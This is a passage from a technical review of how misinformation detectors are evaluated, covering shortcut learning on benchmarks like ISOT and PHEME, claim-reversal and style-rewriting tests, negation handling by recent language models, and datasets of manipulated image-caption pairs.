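ISOT can't be fully split by source because all its true articles come from Reuters, so Verma split it by subject label. Verma trained the models on Reuters politics stories and three groups of false articles, then tested them on Reuters world news and three other groups of false articles. Verma also tested them on later articles and on LIAR, a collection of short political claims checked by PolitiFact. For comparison, Verma trained DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters, on the same articles.

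| Test, by balanced accuracy | Word-count model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Later articles | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Other subjects | 94.8% | 61.3% |
| LIAR | 54.1% | 54.9% |

DistilBERT, the larger model, did slightly better than the word-count model on familiar data and far worse on other subjects. The published rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 7,500 of the 9,700 genuine world news articles, compared with about 530 for the word-count model. It seems to have learned something like "Reuters stories about American politics are true". Its F1 was 99.95% on validation articles from the same subjects as its training data, so the usual way of choosing a model did not reveal the problem. Verma repeated the training five times with different random seeds, and DistilBERT's F1 on the other subjects averaged 26%.

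The word-count model's score of 94.8% is only limited reassurance, because the true test articles still came from Reuters. Its F1 on the same test fell much further, from 99.1% to 80.7%, mostly because only 12% of the test articles were false, down from 46% originally. When Verma restored the original share, F1 was 94.3%. Time made almost no difference, which is consistent with misinfo-general, where new years had a smaller effect.

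The LIAR result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. All the models scored below 56%, the accuracy of calling every claim true. But LIAR's claims average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415, so the format changed as well as the source. LIAR is also hard for stronger models. Thibault and colleagues got an F1 of only 50.7% from GPT-4 without web search, although they grouped the labels differently. Near-chance accuracy on LIAR is therefore good evidence that ISOT training didn't produce a general fact-checker, but weak evidence of how the detector would do on articles from new publishers. A collection of full articles from many publishers would test that better.

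In benchmarks for detecting rumours on social media, a detector can often use the event a post is about as a shortcut to its label. In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) found that Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME give the same label to many very similar posts about one event. Merging data from several sources had also tied the source to the label, and some of the labelling was biased. A random split can put posts about the same event in both the training and test sets, so a detector can recognise the event and repeat its label. Wu and Hooi propose splitting by event instead.

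Thibault and colleagues trained a classifier on only the part of each tweet's ID number that encodes its posting time, and it exceeded 80% F1 on both Twitter15 and Twitter16. GPT-4, which read the tweets but wasn't trained on these labels, scored 66.5% and 55.8% without search. Anyone who compared these scores without checking for the timing shortcut would conclude that the first classifier was better at detecting misinformation, even though it never saw what the tweets said.

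### Rewriting the items

The remaining experiment is to change an item's style while keeping its facts, then see whether the detector's verdict changes. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a large version of this test with 16 datasets and seven detectors. Two detectors were language models, Mistral and Llama 3, prompted without further training. Another two put a small trained classifier on top of a pretrained text encoder, BERT or DeBERTa. The last three, CMTR, DISC and CATCH, were trained detectors that used methods meant to reduce bias.

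They began with shortcuts already in the data. They labelled each item by sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text's wording is to a language model. Then they chose items so that one of these properties was related to the truth label differently in training and in testing. For example, most false items might be negative and most true ones positive in the training set, with the reverse in the test set. Under this arrangement, the DeBERTa detector was 31% accurate on PHEME, compared with 90% after training on a random sample of the same size. On Gossipcop, a celebrity news dataset, changing how perplexity was related to the truth label between training and testing cut accuracy from 79% to 26%.

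On other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, and it sometimes rose. On two collections from the website Kaggle, none of the four tests lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by more than five points. That could be real robustness, or the detector could have been using another shortcut that the tests left in place. The figures for single datasets are also rough. Several of the accuracies, such as 87.5% and 77.8%, match simple fractions like 7/8 and 7/9, which suggests that some test sets were tiny.

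The researchers then added new shortcuts by having Llama 3 rewrite both true and false items, for instance in a formal or informal tone. As before, the link between style and truth changed between training and testing. In a human check, about 91% of rewrites kept their truth status. To counter the shortcuts, the researchers proposed SMF, in which a language model rewrites every item before training and before classification. It can paraphrase the item, summarise it, or make a chosen property neutral. The table gives average accuracy over all 16 datasets, using the best of the three SMF versions in each row.

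| What the rewriting changed | DeBERTa | DeBERTa with SMF | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original text) | 80.2% | – | 58.8% |
| General wording | 11.2% | 36.2% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 45.4% | 52.6% |
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Apparent age of the author | 74.6% | 72.2% | 53.8% |
| Apparent gender of the author | 74.0% | 72.8% | 53.6% |

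The three bias-reducing detectors did little better than DeBERTa, with accuracies between 7% and 23% in the first four kinds of rewriting. Guessing would give about 50% on a balanced test, so an accuracy of 6% means the detector had learned the injected cue thoroughly and was applying it the wrong way round. This is a worst case, because an attacker would normally have to influence the training data as well as the new posts to produce it. The experiment measures how readily a detector learns a cue, not how much accuracy a platform would lose if someone paraphrased its misinformation. The rows on age and gender show little change, probably because Llama 3 was bad at imitating those authors. Annotators could barely tell which kind of author it was imitating.

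Wan and colleagues suggest that the prompted models were stable because they use deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that the models hadn't trained on these items, so they couldn't have learned the injected cue. Their accuracy was also low to begin with.

SMF's largest published gain, 838%, is a rise in DISC's accuracy from 6.8% to 63.9%. Much of the damage remained even with SMF, and DeBERTa stayed below 50% in two of the rows above. Combining SMF's versions can help. On AntiVax, a vaccine dataset, DeBERTa's accuracy under the sentiment test rose from 44.8% with neutral sentiment alone to 69.2% when the neutral text was also summarised. SMF slightly lowers accuracy when there is no strong shortcut to remove, as the age and gender rows show. Wan and colleagues suspect that rewriting sometimes changes whether an item is true, and a summary could leave out the one false detail.

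A developer can also change the facts while keeping the style. Xiao and Mayer tried this on a neural network by Nasir and colleagues that had scored 99.5% on ISOT. They collected 100 recent true articles from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*, and the network accepted 73% of the Reuters articles and 67% of the *Times* articles as true. Then they made half of each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics. The network's accuracy on these altered sets was 51% and 49%, about what a detector would get if it ignored the facts. The samples are small, but this is the most direct evidence that the network's benchmark score did not reflect an ability to judge factual accuracy.

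### How common the problem is

The Nasir test was one of three replications in Xiao and Mayer's survey. The other two also found that detectors relied on less than their designs suggested. TrollMagnifier looks for Reddit accounts that resemble known Russian trolls, using six counts of an account's interactions with them. Only one of the six, the number of comments on posts that trolls had also commented on, consistently gave an accuracy above 60%. The third system, by Baly and colleagues, rates news sites using their articles, Wikipedia pages, social media accounts, web traffic and other features. On 11 of 12 test sets, the articles and Wikipedia pages alone did about as well as all the features combined.

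Three replications are too few to show how common the problem is, especially since Xiao and Mayer had to choose papers whose code and data they could obtain. The survey is better evidence of how widespread the conditions for shortcuts are. Every method it covers for judging whole articles relies on proxies such as style, sentiment or topic instead of checking the facts. Of the papers on articles, 42% trained and tested on the same topic or topics. Across all 248 papers, fewer than 10% tested on current data and fewer than 5% tested in real time.

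These figures describe well-cited work on English text up to 2024, and the survey barely covers detectors built on large language models. They also don't show that shortcuts account for most of any score. Outsiders can't check this for many published detectors because they can't get both the code and the data. Fewer than 30% of Xiao and Mayer's attempts to get both succeeded. The developers could run most of these checks themselves. Verma's full set of word-count experiments on ISOT took about twelve minutes on one processor.

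## Testing whether the detector follows a change of meaning

When Xiao and Mayer put false details into genuine news articles, a network that had scored 99.5% on its benchmark did no better than chance. The network had nothing to check the details against, whereas an evidence-aware detector should do better because the documents it receives may contradict the altered version. Testing this requires pairs of claims that have nearly the same words but opposite meanings.

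*MIRAGE* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025), which presents the MERIT system under another name, describes detectors trained end to end as "susceptible to semantic shifts and cross-modal inconsistencies". The only study it cites for this, *Towards Robust Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection via Improving Semantic Perception* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), used only text. That study is therefore good evidence about small edits that change a claim's meaning, but it provides no evidence about conflicts between an image and its caption.

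### Reversing a claim

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the false claim "Photograph shows bathroom unusually painted floor". One existing detector correctly labeled the claim false, but still labeled it false after they negated it.

To test this at scale, they took the Snopes and PolitiFact claims that Popat and colleagues had collected, along with search results as evidence. For every claim they made a paraphrase, which keeps the original label, and a reversed claim, which gets the opposite label. For example, the claim "Obama charge 28 percent tax on home sales" is labeled false. Its paraphrase, "Obama imposes a 28% tax on home sales", is also false, and the reversed claim, "Obama does not charge 28 percent tax on home sales", is true. A detector built on RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, got the original right and both edited versions wrong.

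The researchers made each kind of edit in two ways, with conventional text-processing methods and with ChatGPT. For reversals, the conventional method added a negation by rule, with a fallback for claims where no negation fits. Seven people then rated the edits of 100 PolitiFact claims from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that a reversal fully reversed the meaning or that a paraphrase fully kept it. The highest possible total was 200.

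| Edits | Paraphrases | Reversed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional methods | 136 | 183 |
| ChatGPT | 175 | 185 |

Some of the conventional paraphrases probably carry the wrong label, since a shortfall of 64 points means that the average rater found something wrong with between 32 and 64 of the 100. The scores below are for the ChatGPT edits.

Even a perfectly reversed claim can have a doubtful label, because the raters judged its meaning and not whether it was true. The reversal of a claim that PolitiFact rated "half true" may well be half true too, but it is labeled false in the extended test set because the original counts as true in the dataset.

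GET, which represents the claim and the documents as graphs of linked words, was the best existing detector on the original claims. On the test set extended with both kinds of edit, its macro F1 fell from 80.0 to 58.7 on Snopes and from 69.1 to 56.5 on PolitiFact. Three other trained detectors scored between 53 and 59 on the extended set. ChatGPT, which received the claim, the documents and instructions but no training on the task, scored 58.5 on Snopes and 58.4 on PolitiFact. Wu and colleagues give no score for ChatGPT on the original claims alone, so we can't tell whether the edits lowered its scores or these datasets were already hard for it.

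### What a single average hides

Wu and colleagues publish one combined score for all three versions. A short calculation that isn't in their paper shows how little we can learn from that score.

Suppose a detector's accuracy on the original claims is a, and it never changes its answer when someone edits a claim. The paraphrases keep their labels, so its accuracy on them is also a. The reversed claims have the opposite labels, so it is right exactly where it was wrong before, and its accuracy is 1 − a. The three versions are equal thirds of the test set, which gives

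accuracy = (a + a + (1 − a)) / 3 = (1 + a) / 3

GET was right on 84.6% of the original Snopes claims, so the formula predicts 61.5% accuracy on the extended set. Its actual accuracy was 60.8%. The formula fits the other trained detectors about as well.

| Detector | Snopes, original | Extended, predicted | Extended, observed | PolitiFact, original | Extended, predicted | Extended, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
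| MAC | 83.3% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 69.1% | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| GET | 84.6% | 61.5% | 60.8% | 69.4% | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| BERT | 78.5% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| RoBERTa | 77.8% | 59.3% | 58.7% | 65.3% | 55.1% | 53.8% |

These detectors may be ignoring the edits. This could happen if they relied mostly on the documents, as Hansen and colleagues' experiments with evidence alone suggest some detectors do. A detector that used only the documents would give all three versions the same verdict if it received the same documents for each.

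But a detector that guessed at random on every edited claim would get the same score, since (a + ½ + ½) / 3 is also (1 + a) / 3. In fact, any two accuracies on paraphrases and reversals that add up to 100% give this score. For GET on Snopes, they add up to about 98%. It could have been right on 85% of paraphrases and 13% of reversals, or on 49% of each. In the first case, GET handles rewording but misses negation. In the second, any rewording makes its verdicts unreliable, perhaps because ChatGPT's full sentences look unlike the clipped originals, and training it on negation would fix only part of the problem. The two examples that Wu and colleagues print include both kinds of error. GET and RoBERTa wrongly changed their verdicts on the paraphrase and wrongly kept them on the reversal.

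So anyone who runs this test should report accuracy separately for originals, paraphrases and reversals. The test needs both kinds of edit. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) tested language models and BERT on claims with 16 kinds of edit, including typos, synonyms and numbers written as words, all meant to preserve the label. They found the models brittle, but a detector that ignored the claim altogether would have seemed perfectly robust. Conversely, a test with only reversals would reward a detector that changed its verdict whenever the wording changed.

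### Training a detector to notice the reversal

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose adds the edited claims to the training data and changes what the detector is trained to minimise. The new loss has four parts:

L = L(original) + w₁ L(reversed) + w₂ L(paraphrase) + w₃ L(contrast)

The weights w are fixed numbers. The first three parts measure how wrong the detector's verdicts are on each version of the claim. The contrast part ignores verdicts and is meant to stop the encoder from giving a claim and its reversal nearly the same numbers. For detectors with a pretrained encoder, it is

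L(contrast) = −ln( e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ)) )

where s₊ is the similarity between the numbers for the claim and its paraphrase, s₋ is the similarity between those for the claim and its reversal, and τ is a constant, here 0.3, that controls how sharply differences count. If both similarities are 0.95, the loss is 0.69. If training lowers s₋ to 0.20 while s₊ stays at 0.95, the loss falls to 0.08. The encoder therefore learns to place paraphrases close together and reversals far apart, however many words they share. In the graph-based version, the other claims in the same training batch also count as examples to move away from.

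| Macro F1 | Snopes, original | Snopes, extended | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | 80.0 | 58.7 | 69.1 | 56.5 |
| GET, edited claims added to training | – | 74.0 | – | 56.7 |
| GET, full method | 77.2 | 80.1 | 68.0 | 61.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.2 | 54.2 | 62.1 | 53.1 |
| RoBERTa, edited claims added to training | – | 75.7 | – | 56.7 |
| RoBERTa, full method | – | 77.9 | – | 62.1 |

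On Snopes the method seems to solve the problem, though performance on the original claims drops by about three points. Most of GET's gain came from training on edited claims, and the new loss added another six points. The part of the loss that mattered depended on the detector. With BERT, adding the contrast part alone raised macro F1 from 54.4 to 76.9. With GET it added less than a point, and nearly all the improvement came from the verdicts on edited claims. The BERT result is surprising because the contrast part contains no truth labels. It is possibly because there are only two verdicts, so pushing a reversal far enough from its original often changes its verdict.

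The results on PolitiFact are much less encouraging, with a best score of about 62, partly because detectors do worse on PolitiFact even before the claims are edited. GET with the full method was right on 68.3% of the original PolitiFact claims. On the extended set, it would also have scored 68.3% if it had followed every edit correctly, or 56.1%, according to the formula, if it had ignored every edit. It scored 61.2%, less than half of the way from 56.1% to 68.3%. On Snopes, it got about 94% of the way by the same comparison.

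The difference between the datasets suggests that the detector learned a shortcut. About 73% of the original Snopes claims are false, so about 73% of the reversed ones are true. A detector that only recognised reversed claims, for instance by the word "not", could call those true and all others false. It would be right on about 73% of the extended set without checking any claim. GET with edited claims added to its training was right on 74.6%. On PolitiFact, where the labels are almost balanced, the best rule of this kind is right on only 52%, and the added claims hardly helped.

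This doesn't prove that GET learned the shortcut, and the full method's 80.6% accuracy on Snopes is well above what the shortcut could produce. But the experiment could not easily rule it out, because Wu and colleagues tested each version of their method on edits made in the same way as its training edits. A detector trained on ChatGPT's reversals was tested on more of them, with the same habits of phrasing. I would trust the result more if a detector trained on the rule-based edits had also done well on ChatGPT's reversals, or on ones written by people. Using equal numbers of true and false originals would remove most of the benefit of the shortcut. So would including claims that already contain a negation, because removing "not" reverses those.

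### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

A developer can also keep the claim fixed and edit the document. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced a benchmark called VitaminC that does this. It uses more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed an underlying fact, along with some synthetic ones. In the Lesk case, the claim might be "The Lesk footbridge opened before 4 May". A version of the encyclopedia article that gives the opening date as 3 May supports the claim, and a version that gives it as 5 May refutes it, though the two differ by only one character.

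Changing the article while keeping the claim fixed exposes a detector that looks only at the claim. It must give the same verdict with both versions of the article, so it is wrong on one of them. A detector that looks only at the documents can still pass, because the documents change. Reversing the claim while keeping the documents fixed exposes that second detector but can miss the first, so an evidence-aware detector should be tested both ways.

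Schuster and colleagues wanted models that adjust when a source changes, as Wikipedia articles do when someone corrects them. Many different editors wrote the real revisions, so a detector is less likely to succeed by learning a single generator's phrasing habits, which is a weakness of Wu and colleagues' test. The synthetic revisions may still have such habits.

Some experiments with edited evidence measure nearly the opposite ability, which is keeping the original answer after the evidence has been altered. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% with sound evidence to 22% with misleading edits and 17% with heavier ones. Deleting important evidence lowered it only to 56%. The correct answer in this test is the one the unaltered evidence supported, so a model that read the altered document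 carefully and believed it would score very low, whereas in VitaminC it would score high. Accuracy so far below chance suggests, if anything, that the model noticed the changes of meaning, so the drop isn't evidence that it misses them. The drop is still a real problem for anyone whose sources may contain planted falsehoods.

### How current language models do

The detectors that Wu and colleagues tested are small by present standards, and the ChatGPT of 2024 is out of date. Older language models had trouble with negation. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Small models still had the problem in 2025. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers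 asked models to identify text with unsupported content, then negated the text and asked again. On one dataset, the F1 score of Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, fell from 82.8 to 28.2.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well larger models handle negation. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. One reformulation added a single negation, as in "Is the ground not wet?" for "Is the ground wet?". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and others answered both versions correctly in 92% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When negation was added to questions the model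 had answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time.

Much of the gap comes from the difference between the tasks. Gu and Chen's questions require the model to change "yes" to "no", while those of Yoon and colleagues require it to find a different answer, to a question that hardly anyone would ask. Misinformation detection is closer to Gu and Chen's task, so I expect a current large model to handle most plainly reversed claims. Yoon and colleagues also found that the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation. They traced this to how the models they examined process "not", which mainly suppresses the original answer and promotes a favourite alternative. When the original answer has strong support, the suppression can be too weak. This is worth testing on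 claims, because if the same thing happens in verification, the errors would occur on reversals of very well-known facts.

Harder negations still cause errors. On Gu and Chen's questions with stacked negations, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for only 50% of questions. Setting it to reason at length raised this to 94%. But on questions about "all" and "some", the same setting lowered the figure from 92% to 20%, because the model kept answering "Cannot be determined" when the answer could be determined. A platform that lets its detector abstain could have the same problem, with many claims left undecided.

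These logic questions come from templates, with no documents to read. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) is the closest experiment to Wu and colleagues' that uses more recent models, and it tests changes to numbers. Aarnes and Setty took real fact-checked claims with their evidence, edited the numbers, and checked every edit by hand. Some edits kept a true claim true, such as changing "12" to "twelve" or "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent". Others made it false, such as writing "fifteen" or "between 30 and 40 percent" instead. They reported results for the two kinds of edit separately, which Wu and colleagues did not do. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models when the prompt contained no examples.

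| Model | True claims, unedited | Number in words, still true | Number in words, now false | Range, still true | Range, now false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 93% | 57% | 80% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 86% | 69% | 70% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 80% | 84% | 44% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 77% | 86% | 73% | 92% |

For each kind of edit, a model that never changed its answer would have accuracies on the true and false versions that add up to 100%. All four models have clearly higher totals. GPT-5's accuracies for numbers in words add up to 163%, so it must have got both versions right for at least 63% of the claims. Averaging the two accuracies would obscure a fault in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It has the highest score on false ranges, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones, so much of that success came from a tendency to reject ranges in general.

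*NumPert*'s most dramatic results should be read with more caution. Replacing the digits with "#" marks cut GPT-5's accuracy to 20%, because *NumPert* counts the masked claims as false and the models usually labeled them true. A claim with its number hidden is arguably neither true nor false. GPT-5 also caught only a third of the claims edited to put a minus sign before a percentage, but there were only 51 of them.

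Showing models a few edited examples in the prompt helped them catch edits but made them less accurate on some unedited claims. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from catching 59% of the minus-sign edits to 88%, while its accuracy on unedited true claims fell from 72% to 63%. It had become more likely to reject claims in general, which a test on edited claims alone would have missed. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) takes the same approach further and trains models on six types of number edit. As with Wu and colleagues' method, the informative test would use a type of edit left out of the training.

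### Writing the test items

A few hundred claims of the kind their detector will check are enough for most developers. Each claim needs a paraphrase and a reversal, and an evidence-aware detector also needs a document edited so that the verdict changes. Plain negations may be too easy for a detector built on a recent language model, so some of the reversals should change a date, a number or a name instead. For example, "Mayor Ana Brandt opened the Lesk footbridge on 5 May" is as false as the version with "did not", but no word in it signals that the claim has been reversed.

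A language model can draft the edits, but people should check them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes the risk for grammar tests in which a model must prefer the acceptable one of two nearly identical sentences. If one language model decides which items are sound and a similar model then takes the test, the first tends to keep items that are easy for both. A model checking reversed claims might likewise discard the subtle ones, which are the most important to test a detector on.

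Besides measuring accuracy on each version, it also helps to count the groups in which the detector got every version right. Gu and Chen call this family consistency, and it can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of their original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the groups. With 350 groups, the margin of error on the 60.3% is about five points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a detector that follows meaning from one that doesn't, but not to rank two good detectors.

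## Testing image-and-text detectors on mismatched and on matching fakes

Many image-and-text detectors judge an item to be probably false if its picture and text disagree. This rule misses forgeries in which the two agree, and it wrongly flags honest news that has a loosely related picture. Whether a detector learns the rule depends largely on the method used to make the fakes in its training data.

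### Where the rule comes from

The rule has some basis in how people produce fake news. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) describes SAFE, an early detector designed on the assumption that the pictures in false stories don't match the text. Some writers choose an eye-catching picture that has little to do with the story, and anyone who invents an event will struggle to find a genuine photograph of it. *How does fake news use a thumbnail?* (2022) found that fake news outlets tend to use photographs less relevant to the text than those in general news.

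But a tendency across outlets is weak evidence about a single post. Honest news uses unrelated pictures too. Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020), in *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, give the example of an article that mentions the British Prime Minister but whose only picture is of the national flag. So on a feed where false posts are rare enough, most of the posts the rule flags will be honest.

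*Cross-modal Consistency Learning with Fine-grained Fusion Network for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2023) presents a detector, CFFN, that treats inconsistency between text and image as evidence that news is fake and consistency as evidence that it is real. It flagged one fake because the text mentioned a fish and the picture showed a pig's head. It classified another fake as real because the word "Together" matched a picture of two people standing side by side, although it could not identify them.

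There is less evidence on unrelated pictures in honest posts. *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022) shuffled the pictures among the tweets in a test set, and the accuracy of detectors trained on normal tweets fell significantly. The text was unchanged, so most of the tweets' claims were presumably as true or false as before. But a wrong picture can make a true tweet misleading, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

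People who learn to look for inconsistencies improve unevenly too. Tan and colleagues asked volunteers whether news articles were written by a person or a machine, and showed some of them examples of conflicts between articles and their captioned pictures. This training raised the share of correct answers from 34% to 79% on genuine articles with machine-written captions, but only from 43% to 57% on machine-written articles with genuine captions. The first gain is partly due to more generous marking, since trained volunteers got credit for reporting any of several inconsistencies.

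### How NewsCLIPpings and DGM4 teach the rule

NewsCLIPpings pairs each caption once with its own photograph and once with another. All the captions and photographs come from real news, so a detector trained on them gets no examples of false claims or edited pictures and can learn only whether a photograph belongs with a caption.

Luo and colleagues made the mismatches in NewsCLIPpings hard to detect. When they gave CLIP a caption, its own photograph and four random ones, it matched the caption to the right photograph 97% of the time without any training on news. They therefore searched for plausible wrong photographs, then filtered the pairs until CLIP scored the genuine photograph higher only half of the time. Volunteers who weren't allowed to use a search engine accepted 96% of the genuine pairs and caught 35% of the false ones. These results and the way the dataset was built don't fit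 the SAMM paper's description of it as randomly paired, with mismatches that are too easy to detect. However, all the fakes in NewsCLIPpings are made the same way, by pairing a caption with the wrong photograph, which limits what it can test. The dataset is still used, for example as the test data in *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025).

The mismatches in DGM4 arise because Shao and colleagues edited faces and captions without coordinating them, and accepted a replacement caption only if its meaning was far from the original's. Their published counts imply that 90,440 of the 152,574 fakes have an edited face and an untouched caption, and that 29,441 have a changed caption and an untouched face. The other 32,693 have both, but in random combinations. Nobody wrote a caption to suit an edited face, though a few pairs might match by accident, such as an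 angry face with a caption that has become negative.

The rule is also part of HAMMER, the detector that Shao and colleagues trained on DGM4. HAMMER uses a contrastive loss, like the one Wu and colleagues used to separate claims from their reversals, but it compares photographs with captions. Training moves a photograph closer to its genuine caption and further from other captions. Normally these would only be the captions of other photographs, but HAMMER's training also pushes apart the photograph and caption in a manipulated pair. If a film star's face replaces Ana Brandt's, training moves the edited photograph away from the caption with Brandt's name.

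That makes sense for a mismatched pair, but for an aligned manipulation, the same loss would push apart a photograph and a caption that fit each other. Shao and colleagues also trained HAMMER to locate the edited face and the replaced words, so it can still learn traces of editing that don't depend on a conflict between the two.

### Fakes made to match

SAMM and MDSM remove the by-product by editing the photograph first and then changing the text to match. For a face swap in SAMM, Shen and colleagues took a random celebrity's face and name from a collection and put the face into a news photograph with one of two face-swapping programs. A language model listed the names in the caption, and a vision-language model identified which one belonged to the original face. The researchers then replaced that name with the celebrity's.

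SAMM's other fakes change an emotion. A vision-language model judged whether a face looked happy or sad, an editing program reversed the expression, and a language model added the new emotion to the caption without changing the event. Shen and colleagues checked 500 outputs from each step that used a language or vision-language model, and over 95% were acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues edited faces in a similar way for MDSM, but they had a vision-language model write a whole new caption from the edited photograph and the names of the people in it. MDSM contains five kinds of fake: a swapped face, a changed expression or other facial attribute, a fabricated text, and each of the two face edits combined with a fabricated text. When only the face is swapped, the caption still names the original person, so it conflicts with the photograph. An overall score on MDSM therefore mixes matching fakes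 with mismatched ones.

Both teams retrained HAMMER and other existing detectors on the new data before testing them. The table gives accuracy on test items from the same source as the training items. The DGM4 and MDSM columns cover only pairs from the *Guardian*. ViLT is a general image-and-text model, HAMMER++ is a later version of HAMMER, and FKA-Owl is built on a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters.

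| Detector | DGM4 | MDSM | SAMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 68.3% | 85.3% | 88.8% |
| HAMMER | 78.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| HAMMER++ | 79.1% | 81.0% | 92.3% |
| FKA-Owl | 83.0% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| AMD (from the makers of MDSM) | 84.6% | 91.4% | – |
| RamDG (from the makers of SAMM) | – | – | 94.7% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that using contrastive learning to look for inconsistencies is ineffective on MDSM because the pictures and text already match. Yet HAMMER did as well on MDSM as on DGM4, and the other detectors did better on MDSM. The datasets differ in size and in their share of fakes, so small differences in scores mean little, but the results give no sign that matching fakes are harder for a detector that has trained on them.

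The detectors probably used other cues. They may have picked up traces that face-editing software leaves in a photograph. They may also have used the wording, because software rewrote the captions of fakes, while the genuine captions came from news organisations. One SAMM caption describes the Greek politician Yannis Varoufakis as "under a cloud due to his current sadness", which is unusual wording for a news caption. Training a detector on the captions alone would show how well it can identify the fakes from their wording.

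Testing whether the old rule fails on matching fakes requires training a detector on older data and running it on the new data without retraining. The nearest result comes from the CORE experiments, where Shen and colleagues trained HAMMER on 3,000 examples from NewsCLIPpings, DGM4 and MMFakeBench. It classified 46.5% of MDSM correctly, but it managed only 47.2% on DGM4 when that was the dataset left out, so the result doesn't show that matching fakes are especially hard to detect. A better test would train HAMMER on all of DGM4 and then compare how many fakes it catches in DGM4 and in SAMM at the same false-alarm rate.

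### What RamDG and AMD use instead

RamDG adds outside knowledge about the people in the caption. It looks up each name in the celebrity collection, which contains each person's photographs, gender, birth year, occupation and main achievements. It then attaches the written details to the caption and combines the stored photographs with the features of the news photograph. Shen and colleagues give the example of a false report that the footballer Lionel Messi has won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A picture of Messi would match the report, but his occupation makes it implausible.

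Without any outside information, RamDG was right on 91.0% of SAMM pairs, slightly less than HAMMER. Adding stored photographs alone raised this to 91.2%, written notes alone to 93.7%, and both together to 94.7%. It makes sense that photographs help so little, because if a forger puts the film star's face above the film star's name, a stored photograph of the star matches both. A note about the star's occupation might at least make a caption about opening a footbridge in Lesk look doubtful.

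However, factual knowledge seems to account for only a small part of RamDG's accuracy. When Shen and colleagues tested it without the lookup on people absent from its training data, it was still right on 94.1% of pairs, compared with 92.0% for HAMMER. RamDG had no notes on these people, so it must have relied mainly on something in the photograph or the wording. The lookup could even provide a shortcut, because every swapped-in name comes from the celebrity collection. If genuine captions name its members less often, finding a match would itself be a sign of a fake.

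AMD focuses on traces of editing. It adapts Florence-2, a small vision-language model, to answer a multiple-choice question about how, if at all, someone manipulated the pair, and to mark the edited face. AMD first passes the picture, the text and some "artifact tokens" (lists of numbers that training adjusts) through an encoder with fixed weights. A small classifier uses these tokens alone to label the pair fake or genuine, so the tokens come to hold information that distinguishes the two. AMD then combines the tokens with fresh copies of the picture and text, which helps preserve what Florence-2 had already learned.

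This step produced most of the accuracy gain. With training on *Guardian* pairs, it raised average accuracy across five news outlets from 82.3% to 87.7%, and the remaining additions raised it to 88.2%. On MDSM, AMD was more accurate than FKA-Owl only on outlets outside its training data.

A detector that relies on traces of editing may miss fakes made with a new program, which may leave different traces. When a forger writes a false caption to suit a genuine photograph, the image contains no traces. AMD was better at recognising edited faces than fabricated text. On items from the outlet it had trained on, its average precision was 88% for changed facial attributes and 80% for fabricated text. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks items with a given manipulation above the others.

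### A different kind of mismatch

Even a detector that looks for mismatches may recognise only the kinds it was trained on. DGM4's edits affect a face or the text, but *DGM4+* (2025) extends it with about 5,000 pairs in which the whole scene is implausible or doesn't fit the caption. *MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) reports 19.1% accuracy for HAMMER on this extension. *SGS* (2025) improved HAMMER's detection of such scenes by adding separate comparisons of the foreground with the text, the background with the text, and the foreground with the background.

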